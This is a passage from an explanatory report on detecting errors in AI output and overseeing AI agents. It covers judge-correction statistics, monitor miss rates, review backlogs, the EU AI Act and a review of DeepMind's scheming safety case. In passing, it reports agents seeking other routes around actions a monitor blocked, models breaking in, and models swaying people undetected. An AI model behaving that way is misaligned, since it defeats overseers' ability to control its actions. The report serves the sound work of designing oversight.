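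variance of t = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/W + t² × s(1 − s)/R] / (s + c − 1)²

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more answers, which is easy to arrange. The other two shrink only if people label more answers. If the calibration set has 100 right and 100 wrong answers and the judge grades a very large number of answers, the interval for the example above runs from about 65% to 80%. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which makes the interval slightly wider.

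In this example, the team would have done better without the judge. If people had labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and the team had counted the correct ones, the interval would have been about 67% to 79%. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to be worth using, and even then it helps only when the true share is near 50%. They tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers and found none good enough, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

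The formula still works if the proportion of wrong answers in the calibration set differs from that in the work being graded. But the judge's chance of accepting a right answer must be the same in both sets, and so must its chance of accepting a wrong one.

### When the correction makes things worse

The formula divides by J, which also determines how much a model can learn from a check with random errors. An error of one percentage point in the share passed therefore becomes an error of 1.8 points in the result when J is 0.55, and ten points when J is 0.1.

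Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the correction made a comparison much worse. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. These were the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
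|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled that model's apparent lead. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to refine it, so a poor judge distorts the estimate less. It put the right model ahead but exaggerated the lead.

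Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and checking whether the values differ. In biology, this check would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, the values were higher and their difference could have been due to chance. Even so, the formula with shared error rates gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points when the two models were practically equal. A small difference in J therefore doesn't make it safe to share error rates, especially when the models are close.

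### Working without a perfect reference

All the methods so far need someone who can tell right from wrong. If that person makes mistakes, even a perfect detector can appear to miss many errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong and the detector flags exactly those. A human labeller also recognises all 100 but mistakenly marks 1% of the sound outputs as wrong, which adds 99. By the labeller's verdicts, the detector missed 99 of 199 errors, or about half. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured this way describe agreement with the labeller.

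In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate both tests' error rates, even if nobody knows the truth about a single case. The method needs two groups with different base rates. Here is an invented example with two checkers and two batches of 1,000 outputs:

| Verdicts | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the output | 285 | 65 |
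| Only checker A flags it | 165 | 105 |
| Only checker B flags it | 115 | 95 |
| Neither flags it | 435 | 735 |

Each batch provides three independent numbers, since the fourth follows from the total. The two batches therefore give six numbers for six unknowns: two miss rates, two false-alarm rates and two base rates. Solving the equations shows that A misses 20% of errors, B misses 30%, and both raise false alarms on 10% of sound outputs. It also shows that 50% of the first batch and 10% of the second are wrong. A second solution swaps "wrong" and "sound" throughout, but we can rule it out if the checkers are better than guessing.

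The method assumes that each checker has the same error rates in both batches and that the checkers err independently of each other, both on wrong outputs and on sound ones. AI judges often break the second assumption by missing the same errors. The calculation then counts their shared mistakes as correct verdicts, so the estimated miss rates are usually too low. With two checkers and two batches, you can't detect this problem from the data, because the method has six unknowns to fit six numbers and can nearly always fit them exactly. A third batch helps because it adds three numbers and only one unknown.

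### Why measured rates expire

A miss rate can go out of date without any change to the detector. Suppose the judge with a specificity of 0.60 starts grading a new version of the same model. The new version is still right 73% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge rejects only 45% of them. The share of answers it passes rises from 80% to 84%. Applying the correction with the old error rates gives an estimate that 80% of answers are correct, so the model appears to have improved by seven points when its accuracy hasn't changed.

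In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found this problem in real coding agents. Three AI judges with fixed instructions graded patches from 35 submissions for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Li compared their verdicts with the test results. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents. When Li corrected comparisons between successive agent versions using the judges' error rates on the older version, the error rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Part of the increase is statistical noise, which the correction also magnifies.

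Some of the "failures" that the judges accepted may have been sound patches that unfair tests rejected. Such patches probably make up a larger share of a strong agent's failures than of a weak one's, so the judges' decline may be smaller than measured. Li notes that no human has independently reviewed the patches yet.

Many teams regularly give their judge the same set of labelled examples to see whether its verdicts have changed. This test can't show whether the judge does worse on a new system's work, because the set contains none of that work.

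The mix of errors can also change while the system stays the same. If a detector misses 5% of calculation errors and 45% of omissions, it misses 25% of errors overall when the two types are equally common. If users start asking for long reports, where nine in ten errors are omissions, the detector misses 41% overall.

For human reviewers, the miss rate also depends on working conditions. People miss a larger share of errors when errors become rare, and doctors accept fewer reminders when they receive more of them. A miss rate measured in a week with 20 alerts a day may be far too low for a week with 200 a day.

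A team should measure a detector's miss rate again whenever the system being checked, its users' tasks or the reviewers' workload changes noticeably. A small, continuous random audit can catch changes nobody noticed. Checking the audit results every week and reacting to the first bad week would cause false alarms, because some weeks look bad by chance. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends a confidence sequence, a kind of confidence interval that stays valid however often people check it.

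### What a report on a detector should state

A reader needs the following information to judge a detector's miss rate:

- the numbers of misses and false alarms, each with its total and a confidence interval, and in plain words, because "false positive" can mean either mistake
- the share of wrong items in the test and the share expected in use
- how many passed items someone checked, and how that person chose them
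- who or what supplied the reference answers, and how often they are wrong
- which kinds of errors were planted, and whether reviewers could recognise them as planted
- which version of which system produced the work, the detector's version and threshold, the date, and the reviewers' workload
- whether anyone corrected the results for the judge's errors, and whether the error rates came from the same system's work

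Most of this fits in a few lines, as in this example: "In October, the monitor missed 30 of 300 planted errors of four kinds (10%, with a 95% interval of 7% to 14%) and flagged 500 of 10,000 correct outputs. Two reviewers checked 2,000 randomly chosen outputs that it had passed and found two more errors, both of a kind nobody had planted."

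## How much safety can detection provide?

Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor misses 5% of the harmful ones. Five of the 100 harmful actions get through every day, or about 1,800 a year. To let through fewer than one a year, the monitor would need a miss rate below about 0.003%. To demonstrate such a rate, by the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch about 110,000 planted harmful actions without a single miss.

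This protection also takes a lot of reviewers' time. If the monitor flags 1% of the harmless actions, reviewers get about 10,000 flags a day, and only about one in a hundred is correct. Reading them at two minutes each takes about 333 hours, a full day's work for 42 people.

### Four ways to reduce the harm

The harm that remains after checking is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = number of actions × error rate × miss rate × average harm per error

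Halving any of the four halves the expected harm, but the effects on the reviewers' workload differ:

| Change | Harmful actions that get through per day | Flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10,100 |
| Agents make half as many errors | 2.5 | 10,050 |
| A better monitor misses half as many | 2.5 | 10,100 |
| The same monitor misses half as many at a lower threshold, with three times the false alarms | 2.5 | 30,100 |
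| Agents take half as many actions | 2.5 | 5,050 |
| Each error does half as much harm | 5, each half as bad | 10,100 |

In this example, giving the agents fewer actions to take saves review time, but making them more reliable saves almost none, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. If they take ten times as many actions, the error rate or the miss rate has to fall to a tenth of its original value to keep the harm constant.

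The harm per error matters most when a few errors cause most of the damage. Suppose 99 of 100 harmful actions cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million. If a detector misses five harmful actions a day, the average daily loss is about $50,500, and all but about $500 of that comes from the $1 million action. Halving the miss rate would save half the money, while removing the permission that makes the $1 million action possible would save about 99%.

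### Alarms that come too late

These calculations assume that catching a harmful action prevents the harm, but an alarm can't unsend an email or reverse a leak. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours, long enough for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 900 actions. An instant alarm would have saved at most 15 minutes.

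Ordinary software can do great damage before anyone stops it. In 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. If the losses built up evenly, the firm would still have lost about $150 million had someone stopped the program after 15 minutes.

A monitor can also check each action before it takes effect, as Claude Code's auto mode does. This prevents the harm from any action it blocks, but every action has to wait for the check, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. Pistillo and colleagues say that agents also look for other ways to do what the monitor has blocked, and that stricter blocking would probably slow the work down.

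### Flags that nobody corrects

A flag prevents nothing if nobody acts on it, and a detector can't flag an error that leaves no trace in the evidence it sees. The share of errors that checking actually stops is therefore:

share stopped = share the detector can see × share of those it flags × share of flagged errors that someone corrects in time

If 90% of errors are visible to the detector, it flags 95% of those, and people correct 80% of what it flags, checking stops 68% of all errors. Out of 100 harmful actions a day, 32 would still cause damage. Even if the detector flagged every error visible to it, 28 would.

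According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. AI systems filter and summarise these, and people review about 50. Reviewing 50 could be enough if, say, only 20 are serious and the filters reliably put them at the top. But Anthropic has said it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review, so the miss rate of the whole process is unknown. The reviews almost always happen within a week, which is soon enough to learn from incidents but too late to stop most of them.

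A sudden rise in alerts would lengthen the delay. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human attention, reviewers would need almost two years to read them at their usual pace, though they would presumably speed up in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws in their agents' work, count how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and report how long corrections take.

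### A simulation of benefit payments

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, varied detection and correction separately. SNAP is the American programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states that pay out too much or too little by a total of 6% or more of their benefits will have to bear part of the programme's cost. One remedy is to have an experienced employee recheck cases before the money goes out. The simulation used real records of past errors to compare three ways of directing these checks:

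- **Risk scores.** A statistical model ranks the cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and a reviewer searches the riskiest ones. Each part of a case takes ten minutes, and the reviewer has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the errors in it.
- **AI flags.** A language model reads every case and points to specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors it can see, and 80% of its flags are real. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors.
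- **Both combined.** Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the cases without flags.

The AI can notice that a clerk typed in the wrong wage, because the payslip is in the file. It can't notice income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. These are the numbers of places that got below 6%, out of the 26 states and the District of Columbia that started at or above it:

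| Assumption | AI flags alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of the errors it can see | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all the errors it can see | 21 | 27 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of the flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Reviewers correct all the flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI can see fewer types of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI can also see unreported and false information | 27 | 27 |

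With AI flags alone, detection and correction matter equally, because detecting 60% of errors and correcting 80% of those removes as many as detecting 80% and correcting 60%. The types of error the AI can detect matter more than either rate. Massachusetts, for example, stayed above 6% even after reviewers had checked every flag, whereas California quickly fell below 6%.

When reviewers combine the two methods, a failed correction does more harm than a missed flag, because a case without a flag may still get an ordinary search, but reviewers who have dealt with a flag don't look at the rest of that case. When Chohlas-Wood let reviewers search the unflagged parts of those cases too, the District of Columbia also reached the target, though most places had to spend more to do so.

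Risk scores alone got 25 places below 6%, but review typically took about seven times as long as with the combined method. Even with a hypothetical score that showed exactly which cases contained errors, review took three times as long, because reviewers still had to find the error within each case. A detector that shows where the error is therefore saves far more time than one that only flags a case as suspect.

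Chohlas-Wood assumed the error rates of the AI and the reviewers, and nobody has yet shown that a language model can find SNAP errors this reliably. Four in five flags are also assumed to be real, compared with only one in a hundred in the agent example. But in every variation of the assumptions that Chohlas-Wood tried, the combined method cost less than risk scores alone in most of the places where both reached the target.

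### When reports arrive faster than anyone can check them

The computer scientist Donald Knuth won't look at any report of errors in his books, which include *The Art of Computer Programming*, if it was submitted after 25 November 2026, until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. He had welcomed such reports for more than fifty years, and he insists on verifying each one himself. In his notice, *Moratorium* (2026), he explains that language models have made his readers so productive that reports now arrive faster than he can read them.

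Correcting errors has replaced finding them as the bottleneck. Knuth took a random sample of the recent reports and found that the vast majority repeated errors already reported. Repeats are not false alarms, so a more accurate detector wouldn't solve this problem. A program that merged duplicates might, but someone would have to trust it not to merge two different errors. The reports had also been useful. Knuth's *Recent News* (2026) page describes a serious bug in one of his old programs that a reader found with Claude's help. On the same page, Knuth still asks readers to check some difficult exercises in which nobody had found a mistake.

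Bad reports can cause the same problem. The Curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. It suspended these payments from February 2026 because of a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist, according to Hackaday's *The Curl Project Drops Bug Bounties Due to AI Slop* (2026). A language model can write such a report in seconds, but a developer needs much longer to find out it is wrong.

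Suppose 100 items arrive each day and the reviewers can properly check 80. After 50 days, 1,000 items are waiting and a new one waits more than 12 days. The reviewers can keep up only by spending a fifth less time on each item. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) therefore argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, and proposes limiting how much enters the queue. But deciding what to let in is difficult. If an AI decides, it can make the mistakes the review was meant to catch, and if people decide, they use up the time the limit was meant to save.

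AI agents are likely to make this worse. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday in November 2026. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more code, and that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who leave the work to agents also gradually lose the knowledge they need to check it. Its evidence comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from chatbots, so it is unclear how quickly this happens to people who supervise agents.

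### Is layered detection good enough?

AI developers who rely on layers of detection have increasingly good monitors, and companies report that these monitors cover nearly all of their agents' work. In 2025 Google DeepMind made a more ambitious argument in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight already prevents all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as good as the best humans at acting covertly before it could cause severe harm. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't that good.

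Stephen Barrett and colleagues examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found that DeepMind had not given practical details of the oversight, such as who reviews what, how quickly they can intervene and how they would shut the model down. They also argue that overseeing an AI differs from overseeing an employee because an AI works faster, many copies of it can make the same mistake at once, and it may produce more than anyone can read. In one of DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

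The reviewers also give examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight, including Knight Capital's loss and a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but CrowdStrike's update cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Both were accidents, so they are weak evidence about how often oversight would miss deliberate sabotage, but they refute the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues don't claim that Gemini would have caused severe harm, only that DeepMind's argument didn't establish that it wouldn't.

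A broader objection is that human oversight can make people accept systems they would otherwise reject. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents on algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some called for officials to use their own discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight that any of these policies called for. For example, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them.

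Green argues that such policies create a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and shift the blame for mistakes from the managers who chose the system to the employees who operate it. In a Wisconsin case that Green discusses, the state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in a program that predicts reoffending, but it allowed courts to use the program as long as judges exercised discretion.

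Green's proposal allows human oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval. Green's own evidence comes from older prediction tools, and in some settings people and AI do well together, as the Swedish breast-screening trial showed. That result supports the proposal, since the trial is the kind of evidence Green asks for, unlike DeepMind's comparison with employees.

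### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
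- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

According to another online edition of *Article 14*, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't set a maximum miss rate, a limit on cases per reviewer or a deadline for responding to an alarm. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight is still difficult to define. A company might satisfy the list above with a trained reviewer, a clear display and a stop button, even if the reviewer had only ten seconds for each case.

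The AI Act's requirement about automation bias may achieve little. Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is more specific. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This improves on the usual second check, in which the second person often knows what the first concluded. However, EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

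### Alternatives to detection

Detection reduces only one of the four numbers that determine the remaining harm. Other measures reduce the rest, and each has its own costs:

| Measure | What it reduces | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors at source | Error rate | More training and testing, later releases | The remaining errors may be harder to catch |
| Narrower permissions | Harm per error, and the number of actions to check | The agent can do less, and people must do or approve the rest | The agent can misuse what it may still do |
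| Reversible actions | Harm per error | Backups, and delays before a change becomes final | Nobody can take back a leaked secret |
| Isolation | Harm outside the test environment | No live data or internet, so less useful work and less realistic tests | Someone may configure it wrongly |
| Proof | Errors of one precisely defined kind | Expert time to define the property and prove it | The definition may be wrong |

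Human approval can take a lot of time. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without any waiting, such a session would be five times as fast. Some of that time is probably spent waiting for new instructions rather than for approval, but the delay helps explain why companies are tempted to loosen permissions. Isolation is often less of a hindrance in tests than in everyday work, because a test rarely needs the real internet. Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented the break-ins by its models.

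These measures work best together. Suppose the company in the first example makes harmful actions ten times rarer, and uses permissions and backups so that only one harmful action in 100 can do lasting damage. Its agents then take about 37 actions a year that can do lasting damage, instead of 36,500. With the same 5% miss rate, the monitor lets through about two of these a year instead of 1,800. Without the other measures, it would need a miss rate of 0.005% to get the same result. This calculation assumes that the monitor stops actions before they take effect and that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as before. The second assumption may be too optimistic, because the errors of better systems tend to be harder to catch.

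### Where detection works well

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), human error detection depends on detectable errors, people who can identify them, and interventions that work. The arithmetic also implies that people must be able to correct errors before the harm becomes permanent, that there must be enough time to check the flags, and that the harm from the remaining errors must be tolerable.

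Checking benefit payments before they go out meets most of these conditions. Reviewers can compare the amounts with documents, and a missed error usually costs a modest sum. Much software development does too, because programs can test the results and errors surface quickly, the second of which is noted in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The paper contrasts this with law, where a qualified person has to assess the work, and with long-term planning, where there is no right answer to compare a plan with and early mistakes affect every later step. Even in software, a security flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it.

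Detection can also be useful when it comes too late to stop an error, because it can reveal a cause that someone can fix. A high miss rate is often acceptable for this purpose. If a fault produces 100 harmful actions a day, a monitor that misses 95% of them still catches about five on the first day, unless it can't detect that kind of fault at all.
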